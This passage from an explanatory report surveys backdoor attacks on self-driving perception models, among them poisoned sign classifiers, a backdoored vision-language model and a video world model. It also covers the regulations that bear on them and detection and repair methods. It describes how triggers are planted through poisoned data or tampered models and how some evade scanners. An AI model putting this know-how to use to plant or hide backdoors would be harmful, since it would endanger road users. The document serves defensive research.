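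In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) attacked DriveVLM, a network of the first kind. (This Wang isn't the one who led the tests on commercial cars.) DriveVLM takes images from six cameras around a car and answers questions about them, such as what another vehicle will do next. The trigger combined graffiti, which the team added to walls in the pictures with an image generator, and a question translated from English into another language, such as Chinese. When both were present, the backdoored model was supposed to add the attacker's text to its answer.

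The abstract gives a success rate of 90% with 10% of the training data poisoned, but in the paper's results both sizes of the model reach 100% at that poisoning rate. The 90% is the larger model's average over poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%.

| Trigger | Smaller model, average success (%) | Larger model, average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti and translated question | 86.67 | 90.00 |
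| Translated question only | 85.00 | 95.00 |
| Graffiti only | 30.00 | 11.67 |
| Small fixed patch, in the style of BadNets | 28.33 | 36.67 |

The translated question accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. On the larger model, the attack worked better with the translated question alone than with the graffiti added. Someone who paints graffiti on a sign can't control the language a car's software uses for its questions, so the bottom two rows matter most for a physical attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that the patch worked poorly because they kept the model's image encoder fixed during training, and that this encoder tends to ignore small patches that have no meaning in the scene.

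A visible trigger can still work on this type of model when it is on the sign itself and the attacker controls the training, as the fluorescent heart in *FIGhost* did.

Before averaging, every success rate in the graffiti study is a multiple of 5%, so the team probably tested only 20 triggered examples per setting. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%. The experiment measured what the model wrote about recorded scenes. It used no vehicle and no closed-loop simulation (one where the car's actions change what its cameras see next), and nobody checked whether a planner would have acted on the model's output.

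### Driving models that predict video

A video world model predicts the next camera frames from the last few, and a second network can use this prediction to plan the car's path. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) plants a backdoor in the world model VaViM and studies its effect on the planning network VaVAM.

The trigger was an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet, not a sign. The team took short clips from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, each with four input frames and four for the model to predict. In each poisoned clip, the team added the rider to the first four frames and left the last four, which show a clear road, unaltered. The model thus learned to predict that such a rider would vanish. A reviewer who looked only at the last four frames would find nothing wrong.

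The team then trained the planning network on top of the backdoored video model, using correct driving paths and leaving the video model unchanged. The table shows how often each failure occurred when the rider was visible in all four input frames.

| Poisoned share of training clips (%) | Rider missing from the prediction (%) | Car drives on when it should yield (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
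| 0 | 18.8 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| 2.5 | 86.2 | 83.8 | 70.0 |
| 5 | 92.5 | 90.3 | 86.2 |

Even without a backdoor, the model left the rider out of its prediction almost a fifth of the time, so poisoning accounts for about 74 percentage points of the 92.5%. The planner's training data contained no poison, but the planner still learned to rely on a prediction that left the rider out. Checking the planner's data would therefore not protect a developer who downloads the video model.

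The trigger wasn't very precise. A rider in blue disappeared from 34.2% of predictions and a yellow bicycle from 39.9%, about twice the rate at which the unpoisoned model omitted the yellow-helmeted rider. If the unpoisoned model omits blue riders and yellow bicycles no more often than that, testing with ordinary cyclists might reveal the problem. When the rider was visible in only some of the input frames, the combined failure rate at 5% poisoning fell from 86.2% to 64.8%.

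Shuai and colleagues counted a planned path as unsafe if it continued forward where the car should have yielded. They didn't use a vehicle or measure collisions. In a closed-loop simulation or on a road, the car would receive new frames a moment later and plan again with the rider closer, so a single bad plan might not lead to a crash. A crash would probably follow if the rider also vanished from each new prediction. The paper lists only 28 validation clips for the attack at 5% poisoning, but 92.5% of 28 isn't a whole number, so the rates must be based on some other count.

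The result suggests that a backdoor can pass through a chain of networks without anyone tampering with the driving decisions. The obvious equivalent for signs would be a poisoned clip that shows a stickered stop sign in the first half and no sign in the second, but this study didn't test one.

### How likely is a tampered recogniser?

All of this requires someone to have already planted the backdoor, through the training data, an outsourced trainer or a downloaded model. The best available evidence on how open these routes are to attackers comes from *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 people who work with AI, conducted between April and July 2023. Only about 25 of them (9.2%) worked for carmakers or their suppliers, and the survey may not reflect how firms obtain data and models today.

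Of the participants, 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that the data were public. Only 4.7% said that outsiders could reach both the training data and the finished model's inputs, as a backdoor attack requires. Anyone can walk up to a road sign, so outsiders can almost always reach the inputs of a sign-recognition model. The 6.6% figure is therefore a better guide than the 4.7% to how often such models are exposed to backdoor attacks.

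Even that figure doesn't account for attackers who could alter pictures on the Internet before a firm collects them for a closed dataset. Among the participants with closed data, 47.1% used no public data, but 17.4% took more than half of their data from public sources.

An attack also depends on how much of the training data is poisoned. In an earlier review of 32 backdoor papers, 20 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Few participants took that much of their data from public sources, since most relied on these sources either heavily or not at all. An attacker may need to alter far less data for a sign classifier, as Milakovic's did, but probably more for a road-scene detector.

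Publishing a tampered model looks like the more practical way to put a backdoor in a detector. The publisher doesn't need access to anyone's dataset, and nearly half of the survey's participants fine-tuned models from third parties. The survey doesn't break down its answers by industry, so it doesn't show how common fine-tuning third-party models is among carmakers' suppliers.

Researchers planted every sign backdoor described so far. None of their papers reports finding one in a production car, and the poisoning incidents that NIST describes don't involve road signs. This is weak evidence that production cars have no such backdoors, because a driver whose car misreads a stickered sign would probably blame dirt or glare, and the maker's usual accuracy tests wouldn't expose the cause. An investigator would need the model, a picture of the sign and a reason to suspect the sticker to identify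 a backdoor.

### What the rules require

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is the main cybersecurity rule for cars in Europe and several other markets. It comes from UNECE, the United Nations body that sets common technical rules for vehicles. A carmaker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it manages cyber risks during development, production and the years after production ends. For each new type of vehicle, it must also carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, deal with the risks it finds and test whether its measures work. The authority must refuse approval if the carmaker skips the assessment.

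The regulation never mentions machine learning or training data. It does contain several duties that could apply to a backdoor:

- The maker must identify and manage risks from its suppliers, which should include whoever provides images or trained models.
- The assessment must consider a long list of threats. One is hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack", which describes a backdoored recogniser quite well. Others are insiders who abuse their access to servers, and software that someone has manipulated before an update.
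- The assessment must also cover any other relevant risk, even if it isn't on the list.

For software engineered to enable an attack, the only prescribed remedy is to follow best practice in development. An inspector could reasonably ask where the sign images came from, but the text does not require a maker to search a trained model for hidden triggers. It is also unclear whether the list covers the sticker. The nearest entry is about physical manipulation of the car's systems, and its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor.

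UNECE also requires makers to monitor vehicles on the road for attacks, to report at least once a year and to keep data that would help investigators reconstruct an attack. This could help expose a backdoor if the data included pictures of misread signs, because an analyst might notice that the signs all had a yellow square on them. The regulation doesn't specifically require makers to keep such pictures.

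A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals directly with AI in vehicles. It is a specification from the international standards organisation, not a law. According to its official abstract, it covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults in AI components. Deliberate tampering isn't on that list. The contents pages show a long chapter on data, with sections on analysing a dataset's safety, verifying it and maintaining it. A check for poisoned images would fit there. But a dataset can meet every target for coverage and label quality and still contain 50 stop signs with yellow squares, so a safety check won't necessarily catch an attack.

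Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses poisoning. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components. This would cover all three ways of planting a backdoor, but the article doesn't apply directly to cars.

The reason is that the Act divides existing product safety laws into two groups. For high-risk systems covered by the first group, Section A, the Act applies alongside the product law, as the Council of the European Union explains in the introduction to the 2026 amendments. Vehicle approval law is in the second group, Section B, for which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that only Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 apply, apart from some conditional rules on test programmes. Article 15 therefore doesn't apply. The amendments took effect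 on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, but the original Act had already exempted vehicles in much the same way.

The Act can still affect cars indirectly. Some of the articles that do apply amend the EU's vehicle laws to require the European Commission to consider the requirements for high-risk systems when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Those rules could include a duty to protect a sign recogniser's training data. Until the Commission writes such a rule, a European carmaker's duty to look for poisoned sign images comes mainly from the general risk assessment in Regulation 155.

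## Finding a hidden trigger in a trained model

A carmaker that buys a finished sign classifier has its weights and some correctly labelled photographs of signs, but doesn't know what the trigger might be. There are too many possible stickers to test one by one. Trigger inversion instead computes which mark would work best as a trigger for the model. Wang and colleagues introduced the method in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), and later papers on scanning whole models routinely use it for comparison.

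### Searching for the smallest mark

During training, a program adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone. Inversion does the reverse. The weights stay fixed while the program adjusts a mark that it draws on every image, using the same mask $m$ and pattern $t$ as the formula for drawing a trigger. For each class $c$, it looks for

$$\min_{m,\,t} \; \sum_{x} L\big(F_\Theta((1-m)*x + m*t),\; c\big) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}$$

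The first part is the usual loss, summed over clean images of many kinds of sign, and it is low when the network puts the marked images in class $c$. The second part adds up the mask values, which gives roughly the number of pixels the mark covers, and the weight $\lambda$ balances the two parts. Without the second part, the program could paste a whole picture of a 110 km/h sign over every image, which would work on any network. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the mark covers as few pixels as possible but still sends more than 99% of the images to class $c$.

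The buyer doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the program finds the smallest mark that makes the model assign images to each class, then compares the sizes of the marks. The mark for the target class should be no larger than the attacker's trigger, because the trigger already makes the model choose that class, while the other classes need bigger marks.

### A small example with five classes

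To decide which masks are abnormally small, Wang and colleagues take the median mask size and measure how far each class lies from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Each class with mask size $s_c$ then gets a score:

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|s_c - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Medians work well here because one extreme value barely changes them. A class is suspicious if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

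Suppose a classifier has five sign classes, and the search produces sizes with a median of 61 and a MAD of 5. The denominator is then 7.4.

| Class | Mask size (pixels) | Distance from the median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 70 | 9 | 1.2 |
| 50 km/h | 66 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Stop | 61 | 0 | 0.0 |
| No entry | 58 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 110 km/h | 14 | 47 | 6.3 |

The 110 km/h class stands out clearly. But the test would still have flagged it, with an index of 2.3, if its mask had covered 44 pixels instead of 14. A mask of 44 pixels isn't much smaller than one of 58, and a network without a backdoor might produce it because 110 km/h signs are a little easier to imitate. With so few classes, the test can easily raise a false alarm.

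False alarms become more likely with more classes, so a threshold of 2 is a rule of thumb and doesn't guarantee 95% confidence. If mask sizes were independent and followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of ordinary values would fall more than two standard deviations below the middle, and a clean network with 43 classes would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Real mask sizes may not behave this way, and the clean GTSRB network in *Neural Cleanse* passed the test.

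### The result on GTSRB

For their traffic-sign test, Wang and colleagues trained a network with a backdoor triggered by a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner of the crop. The backdoor worked on 97.4% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images was 96.5%, compared with 96.8% for a network without the backdoor. The scan flagged only the target class. The recovered mask had a size of 14.7, close to the trigger's true size of 16, and appeared in the same corner, although some of its pixels were not white.

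All six backdoored networks in the main experiment had an index above 3, and the six clean versions stayed below 2. One of the six backdoored networks recognised traffic signs, and the other five recognised digits or faces. In two of the face networks, the scan also flagged classes that the backdoor did not target, including 23 in one network. Six networks of each kind are enough to show that the idea works, but far too few to establish a false-alarm rate.

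The team then varied the attack on GTSRB. Using triangles, checkerboards or squares of randomly coloured pixels as triggers didn't prevent detection. A larger white square did, but only above 14 by 14 pixels, or about 19% of the image. At that point its mask was as large as those of ordinary classes. A Post-it note on a sign covers far less of the image, so its size wouldn't prevent detection.

Infecting many classes at once also hid the backdoors. When more than eight of the 43 classes had their own triggers, small masks were no longer unusual enough to count as outliers. The search still recovered all the triggers, so a person looking at the 43 masks might have noticed them.

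A backdoor that affects only some signs is harder to find. An attacker may want only stop signs misread, but the search described above looks for a mark that makes the model read every sign as the target class. Wang and colleagues suggest searching separately for each pair of true class and target class, which worked in a test on handwritten digits. GTSRB has 1,806 such pairs. At about 100 seconds per search, the speed a later study measured on its own computer, searching them all would take about 51 hours.

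### Why a plain square is easy to recover

Inversion searches for the mark by gradient descent. At each step, the program calculates which small changes to the mask and pattern would lower the loss most, and makes them. This works well if partly correct marks already have some effect, because the loss then falls as the mark gets closer to the trigger.

In *Gradient Shaping* (NDSS 2024), Zhu, Tang and colleagues measured how much a trigger can change before it stops working. Their "trigger effective radius" is the smallest change to the pixels under the trigger that makes the network drop the attacker's label, averaged over many images. If the radius is large, the backdoor also responds to many imperfect copies of its trigger, and the loss slopes gently towards the real trigger from far away. If the radius is small, the slope is steep and narrow, and the search can step over the trigger or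 settle on some other mark.

The team compared ten published attacks on CIFAR-10's small photographs, using ten clean and ten backdoored networks for each attack. Neural Cleanse generally detected attacks with a larger radius better, and radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in its performance. That figure is rough because it comes from only ten attacks, but the explanation fits how networks learn. A geometric shape is a simple feature, and Zhu and colleagues found that networks often tolerated more noise on the trigger than on the features they need for their ordinary task.

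They also showed that an attacker can make the radius smaller without weakening the backdoor, and that this defeated the inversion methods they tested. I expect a less tolerant trigger to fail more often on a road. The increase may be small, though, because the chipped-paint backdoor of Jiang and colleagues still worked on real signs after near-miss training made it far more selective.

Some triggers don't fit the formula. A mask and a pattern can describe a square, a laser spot or a painted heart, but not the tilt of a sign, because tilting moves every pixel of the sign instead of covering a few. A colour filter over the camera changes the whole picture, so its mask would be as large as the image. *BEAGLE* (2023) uses several attacks, including one that warps the image almost invisibly, to show that an inversion method that works for one kind of trigger may fail for another, and the buyer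 doesn't know which kind to expect.

Natural-looking triggers are also hard to identify because a clean network responds to natural features too. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes Neural Cleanse recovering near-perfect "triggers" for classes that nobody had attacked. On CIFAR-10, the recovered trigger for the class "airplane" looked like an aeroplane. The paper also notes that the search can get stuck and miss even the small patches it was designed to find.

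### Thousands of sign classifiers for practice

A few networks trained by a detection method's inventors are a poor test of it, so IARPA, the U.S. intelligence community's research agency, paid for a much larger test. Its TrojAI programme started in 2020, and NIST built the models and ran the tests.

NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* documents the first round. NIST gave the teams 1,000 classifiers, half of them backdoored, and identified the backdoored ones. Each classifier had learned to recognise five invented traffic signs, drawn by computer and pasted onto photographs of roads, with the weather, angle and position varied. All classified more than 99% of clean images correctly. The trigger was a polygon with 3 to 12 sides in one random colour, placed on the sign. It covered about 2% to 10% of the sign in some models and 16% to 24% in others. Even the smallest covered about twice as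 large a share of the sign as a Post-it note would on a real one.

The teams then submitted programs, which NIST ran on 100 hidden models and later on another 100. The size of the polygon and the share of poisoned images had little effect on how hard a backdoor was to detect. This may be consistent with the failure of Neural Cleanse on large squares, because those squares covered a fifth or more of the whole image, while a polygon covering a fifth of a sign takes up less of a road scene.

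The second round was harder. According to NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, the classifiers now had between 5 and 25 classes and used 23 network designs. Some triggers were polygons, and others were Instagram-style filters that changed the colours of the whole picture. A trigger could affect one class, two classes or all of them.

NIST trained the models for the third and fourth rounds to resist adversarial patterns, to reduce the number of marks that could fool a model without a backdoor (NIST, *Round 3 Test Dataset*; NIST, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge Round 4 Train Dataset*). *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), also describes models with up to four triggers, and triggers that worked only on one kind of sign, in one place or in one colour. NIST taught models these conditions by including training images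 that showed the trigger in the wrong circumstances but had the correct label.

### How well the teams did

The usual score was the AUC, the chance that a detection program gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program gets 1. The table shows the trigger inversion results that Reese and colleagues report for three of the funded teams.

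| Round | Practice models | Hidden models | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 1,104 | 288 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 1,008 | 576 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 1,007 | 576 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |

The best program in the first round did better than any of these. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports an AUC of 0.97 for a team called IceTorch on the last 100 models, ahead of 0.92 for Perspecta. NIST had set a target for a stricter measure, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Four teams met it on the first set of hidden models, but only IceTorch and Perspecta met it again on the second, so some of the earlier success was probably due to luck or repeated tuning against the first set.

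Because of a software bug, four of the practice models and two of the first 100 hidden ones were labeled as poisoned but contained no trigger. A perfect program would have been marked wrong on those two.

An AUC of 0.9 is good evidence that inversion can find triggers made of coloured shapes on signs in models its users have never seen. It is weaker evidence that a carmaker could do the same with a classifier it has bought, because the teams had about a thousand labelled models from the same source to practise on and a carmaker with one classifier to check has none. SRI's program searched for several candidate triggers per model and passed their shape, colour and effect to a second network, trained on the practice models to recognise real triggers. Reese and colleagues report that its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in practice models.

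False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Many came from natural trojans, the final report's term for shortcuts that a model picks up from ordinary data. A model might associate cows with grass, for example. The Purdue team wrote a filter for such cases that compares what a recovered mark changes inside the network with the ordinary differences between the two classes. If the mark only replaces the features that distinguish a stop sign from a yield sign, the filter treats it as natural. A planted yellow square should also change something else. The filter improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

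Object detectors took far longer to scan because the scanner must also choose a box for the mark. In one object-detection round, NIST allowed ten minutes per model, while existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse needed an average of 50 hours. Purdue's ODSCAN saved time by testing only the most promising pairs of classes and boxes and by limiting the search to polygons. It finished within a few hundred seconds and correctly judged 94% of 594 detectors, compared with 61% for adapted older methods. The polygon limit suits stickers, but it makes success depend partly on guessing the trigger's form.

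### Scans that take milliseconds

Inversion is slow because it solves a new search problem for every class. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri (2020) instead proposed feeding a network a few fixed test images and using its outputs to judge whether it is clean or backdoored. Each scan takes only a few runs of the network, but preparation takes more work because the program that judges the outputs must first be trained to tell clean networks from backdoored ones. The experiments covered thousands of networks, including some trained on GTSRB.

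A method from 2026 doesn't run the network at all. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, examine only the last layer, which turns the network's features into class scores. The score for class $i$ is

$$z_i = w_i \cdot f(x) + b_i$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of features, $w_i$ the weights for that class and $b_i$ a constant. For the backdoor to work, the target class must win whenever the trigger's features are present, whatever else is in the picture. Training achieves this by changing $w_i$, $b_i$ or both, and the change often leaves the target class looking different from the others.

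Earlier work had checked only whether one class had an unusually high average weight. Yu and colleagues found that, depending on the network and the trigger, a backdoor may instead raise the constant or change only the spread of the weights. Their program, DFBScanner, combines up to 62 such measures into a profile and flags a model if its profile differs too much from the average profile of clean models.

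Researchers tested a detection method against older ones on 720 backdoored and 78 clean GTSRB classifiers, covering ten kinds of attack and six network designs. Two of the older methods, FreeEagle and BARBIE, check the network's later layers for anomalies and work without images.

| Method | Backdoored models caught (%) | Clean models flagged (%) | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 54.2 | 12.8 | 73 minutes |
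| FreeEagle | 46.1 | 10.3 | 5 minutes |
| BARBIE | 86.7 | 61.5 | 60 minutes |
| Average weight only | 75.7 | 9.0 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| DFBScanner | 99.0 | 0.0 | 1 millisecond |

On a larger set of 2,580 backdoored and 150 clean GTSRB models, DFBScanner detected 98.4% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged one clean model. It did less well on CIFAR-10, where it detected about 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 7% of the clean ones.

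The 54% figure for Neural Cleanse is probably too pessimistic for a buyer worried about stickers. Most of the ten attacks used warped, blended or otherwise faint triggers, and Yu and colleagues say that it performed well on the simple patches. The team shortened the test by searching only for the suspected target class, but the 73 minutes are for all 43 classes.

DFBScanner runs quickly, but Yu and colleagues first had to train 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose its measures and set its thresholds. The version in the table also has separate settings for each combination of dataset and network design. A website that hosts thousands of standard models could spread that work over many scans, but a carmaker with a custom network would have to train its own reference models on similar sign images. If it can do that, it could train the recogniser itself.

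### What a clean scan is worth

The value of a scan depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that one in 100 available sign classifiers has a backdoor, and that the two methods perform as they did on GTSRB, with DFBScanner's rates taken from the larger set.

| Method | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan | Chance of a backdoor after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.5% | 4% |
| DFBScanner | 0.02% | 60% |

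A clean result from Neural Cleanse would only halve the buyer's risk, from 1% to about 0.5%, while one from DFBScanner would reduce it about sixtyfold. But these figures assume that the attacker picks from the same ten attacks as the researchers and trains the model in much the same way. Neither method can rule out a backdoor built to avoid it, and Zhu and colleagues show that such backdoors exist for inversion methods.

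A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded network should scan it for backdoors both before and after fine-tuning, and again after every update from a supplier. The latent backdoor described by Yao and colleagues targets a class that the downloaded network doesn't yet have, so a search through the network's classes can't find it until the developer adds that class.

An alarm doesn't prove an attack either. With Neural Cleanse and the assumed 1%, 24 out of 25 alarms would be false. A scan of the weights gives the buyer little more to investigate than a score and a suspected class. Inversion produces a picture of a mark, which the buyer can print, stick on a real sign and photograph from several distances. The mark may not look like the attacker's sticker. Wang and colleagues tested inversion on two face networks whose makers had computed the triggers to excite particular neurons. The recovered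 marks were less than a sixth of the true size and in a different place.

Reese and colleagues suggest using a quick scan of the weights to pick out suspicious models and inversion to check them. If a small printed mark then makes the classifier misread real signs, the carmaker has a safety problem whether someone planted the weakness or the model learned it by accident.

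## Filtering inputs and repairing a backdoored model

A carmaker that confirms a hidden trigger can reject the model or try to repair it. A developer who still has the training data can act earlier by removing poisoned images or changing how the network learns from them. Software in the car can also test each image before accepting the network's classification.

### Labels and suppliers

The simplest check is to look through each class for pictures that don't belong. Milakovic's small yellow square needed 52 poisoned images, about 7% of the stop-sign class. A reviewer who looks at 50 random pictures from that class has a 97% chance of finding at least one 120 km/h sign. Doing this for all 43 GTSRB classes means looking at 2,150 pictures, which takes a few hours.

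Clean-label poisoning defeats this check because every label is correct. The reviewer would have to notice that many 100 km/h signs carry the same green rectangle, and the resizing trick of Reif and colleagues hides the rectangle in the full-size picture. Viewing the images at the network's input size would reveal it.

Records of who supplied each image help against both kinds of poisoning. They let a developer limit how much comes from any one supplier and remove all of a supplier's images if a backdoor turns up later, though they don't show which images are poisoned. A developer can also train the model with and without each supplier's images and compare the results. This identifies a supplier whose data make the model worse in general, but a comparison on clean signs may miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model reads those signs about as well as a model without one.

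### Sorting images by what they activate

Chen and colleagues proposed activation clustering in 2018 as a way to find poisoned training images by examining a network's activity instead of the pictures themselves. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training image through it, and records the activity in the last hidden layer. A program then splits the images of each class into two groups, putting images with similar activity together.

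Suppose the 110 km/h class contains real 110 km/h signs and some stop signs with yellow squares. The network gives them all the same label, but it responds to the digits on the real signs and the squares on the stop signs. Splitting the class by these responses should separate the real signs from the poisoned ones, which will usually be the smaller group. After a person checks the suspicious group, the developer removes or relabels it and retrains the network from scratch.

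Clean-label poisoning also weakens this method. The poisoned pictures show real, correctly labelled signs, so they activate the same digit features as clean pictures in that class and differ only in the model's response to the trigger.

Even dirty-label poison doesn't always separate well from clean data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* plots a network's internal features for CIFAR-10 images, some of them poisoned with a BadNets patch. The poisoned images formed a fairly isolated group in a network that started from ImageNet weights, but were mixed in with the clean ones in a network trained from scratch. The plots are a rough guide because they reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, but they suggest that clustering works better for fine-tuned sign recognisers than for those trained from scratch.

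Milakovic tested activation clustering and fine-pruning on several image datasets and found that the network, the dataset and the defence's settings could all greatly affect the results. Combining defences sometimes helped. Wenger and colleagues tested four defences, including activation clustering, on their photographs of faces with real objects as triggers, and found that none worked.

### A decoy for the backdoor

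A developer who suspects that the training data is poisoned but can't find the poisoned examples can change the training method instead. The decoy-shortcut study adds a second, very shallow branch to the network, running from the image straight to the final classifier. Triggers are easier to learn than signs, so this branch can learn a yellow square quickly even though it is too simple to learn signs well.

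During training, the network's answer is a weighted mix of the two branches:

$$P(x) = w_o P_o(x) + (1 - w_o) P_h(x), \qquad w_o = \frac{E_o}{E_o + E_h}$$

Here $P_o$ and $P_h$ are the class probabilities from the main branch and the decoy. $E_o$ and $E_h$ are their entropies, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which are near zero when a branch puts almost all its probability on one class and higher when it spreads it over many. The branch with the less certain prediction therefore gets more weight, so the main branch can learn the easy clean images that the decoy learned first.

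Additional loss terms train the two branches to use different features and make different predictions. Once the decoy has learned to predict "110 km/h" whenever it detects a square, these terms push the main branch away from that prediction. After training, the developer deletes the decoy and keeps the main branch.

The study compared this defence with others on GTSRB, using a small network and seven attacks, two of them clean-label. The table shows the results in per cent for a BadNets patch, for the clean-label stripes of Barni and colleagues, and on average.

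| Defence | Trusted images it needs | ASR, patch | ASR, stripes | ASR, average | Clean accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100.00 | 100.00 | 91.29 | 96.90 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | None | 6.00 | 100.00 | 52.33 | 89.05 |
| ESTI | 1% of the training data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.78 | 83.71 |
| Fine-pruning | 5% | 0.19 | 10.35 | 7.08 | 94.45 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 5% | 0.37 | 0.64 | 2.70 | 94.53 |
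| Decoy branch | None | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 96.14 |

Anti-Backdoor Learning and ESTI try to separate poisoned images from clean ones during training. Anti-Backdoor Learning, from Li and colleagues, sets aside the images whose loss falls fastest and later trains the network to forget them. This method worked on the patch but failed completely on the stripes. It also did badly on some dirty-label attacks, so correct labels aren't its only problem. Methods that sort the data also set aside some images when nothing is poisoned, which lowers accuracy.

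The decoy did best overall and lost less than one point of clean accuracy. For another network, accuracy averaged 88.5% across the nine rarest GTSRB classes the study lists, compared with 89.0% for a network trained on clean data. One of these classes gained ten points and another lost five. On CIFAR-10, training took about 27% longer than normal.

The 0.07% calls for caution because the main branch learns to avoid the attacker's label on poisoned images, not necessarily to predict the correct one. In one CIFAR-10 example, it gave a poisoned image a label that was neither the correct one nor the attacker's, with near certainty. The study reports clean accuracy and ASR but not how often the model classifies triggered signs correctly.

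The method also has a setting for how hard to push the branches apart. On GTSRB, where many classes look alike, the defence kept failing until the team doubled the value used on CIFAR-10. The team then had to lower it again during training to protect clean accuracy. They could see this from the ASR, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR and would have to trust the published setting.

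All these triggers were drawn by software. The poisoning rates tested on CIFAR-10 ranged from 1% to 50%, while Milakovic's backdoor needed only 0.15% of the training set. At that rate, a decoy has fewer poisoned examples to learn from and might not learn the trigger before the main branch does.

### Pruning the idle neurons

Someone who buys a finished classifier can't add a decoy but can repair the model with trusted sign photographs. Fine-pruning targets neurons like those Gu and colleagues found in their U.S. network, which stay quiet on clean signs and become active when the trigger appears. The owner runs the trusted photographs through the network, records the average activity of each neuron in a late layer, and removes the least active ones until accuracy on clean signs starts to fall too far. A short round of ordinary training on the same photographs then restores some of the lost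 accuracy.

On GTSRB, this almost eliminated the patch backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The attack success rate was still 10% to 14% for four of the other attacks, including both clean-label ones. A trigger that shares neurons with ordinary sign features can survive pruning, and removing those neurons would reduce clean accuracy.

Neural Attention Distillation repairs a model without pruning. The owner fine-tunes one copy of the backdoored model on trusted images to serve as a teacher, then trains the backdoored model so that its attention falls on the same parts of each picture as the teacher's. On average, this removed backdoors better than fine-pruning, with about the same clean accuracy. Both methods used a set of trusted images equal in number to 5% of the training set, or nearly 2,000 for GTSRB. These tests, too, used only drawn triggers.

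### Repairing a sign detector

Detectors are harder to repair. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett and colleagues retrained their backdoored sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, about 2% or 4% of the training data, and repeated each test with ten random selections of images. They used ordinary fine-tuning and a variant called FT-SAM, which searches for weights that still work after small changes. The disappearance backdoor usually still hid more than 40% of triggered signs. The misclassification backdoors also remained a serious threat, except for the older BadDet attack on FCOS after FT-SAM.

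Training on clean images does little to change a backdoor because those images never activate it. Adversarial fine-tuning computes small changes to clean images that make the model fail, then trains the model to classify the changed images correctly. In a backdoored model, these changes tend to exploit the same shortcut as the trigger, so they act as substitutes for the unknown trigger.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, adapted this to detectors. Their recommended version has three steps:

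1. The program picks one sign in a clean road scene, preferring signs that the detector already finds correctly and with high confidence.
2. It changes the pixels inside that sign's box, by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, until the detector is closer to failing. The owner doesn't know whether the backdoor renames signs or hides them, so the search favours whichever failure is easier to cause.
3. It trains the detector on the original and the altered scene, with an extra loss for the boxes matched to the chosen sign.

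For each of those boxes, the extra loss is

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\tau - s_{\text{true}}}\right) + \ln\left(1 + e^{s_{\text{wrong}} - \tau}\right)$$

where $s_{\text{true}}$ is the score for the correct class, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest score for any other class and $\tau$ is the score a detection needs to count. The first term pushes the correct name above the threshold and the second pushes every wrong name below it. An ordinary detection loss adds up corrections from the whole scene, most of which is background, so the correction for one sign can get lost.

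The team tested this on MTSD with 100 clean images, which they count as 5% of the data. The table gives median percentages over three detectors and several attacks, all using drawn triggers. Clean mAP is a percentage of its value before repair, so a figure above 100 means retraining raised it. The "simpler" version picks signs at random and searches for any change that raises the classification loss. It keeps the extra loss term.

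| Repair | Clean mAP | ASR | TDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 105.3 | 72.2 | 35.9 |
| Pruning | 101.8 | 87.0 | 13.2 |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | 106.6 | 74.7 | 34.8 |
| FT-SAM | 93.1 | 65.3 | 42.7 |
| Adversarial, recommended | 90.5 | 3.7 | 86.1 |
| Adversarial, simpler | 99.4 | 7.2 | 91.6 |

Both adversarial versions are far better than the rest. They also restore the correct name on most triggered signs.

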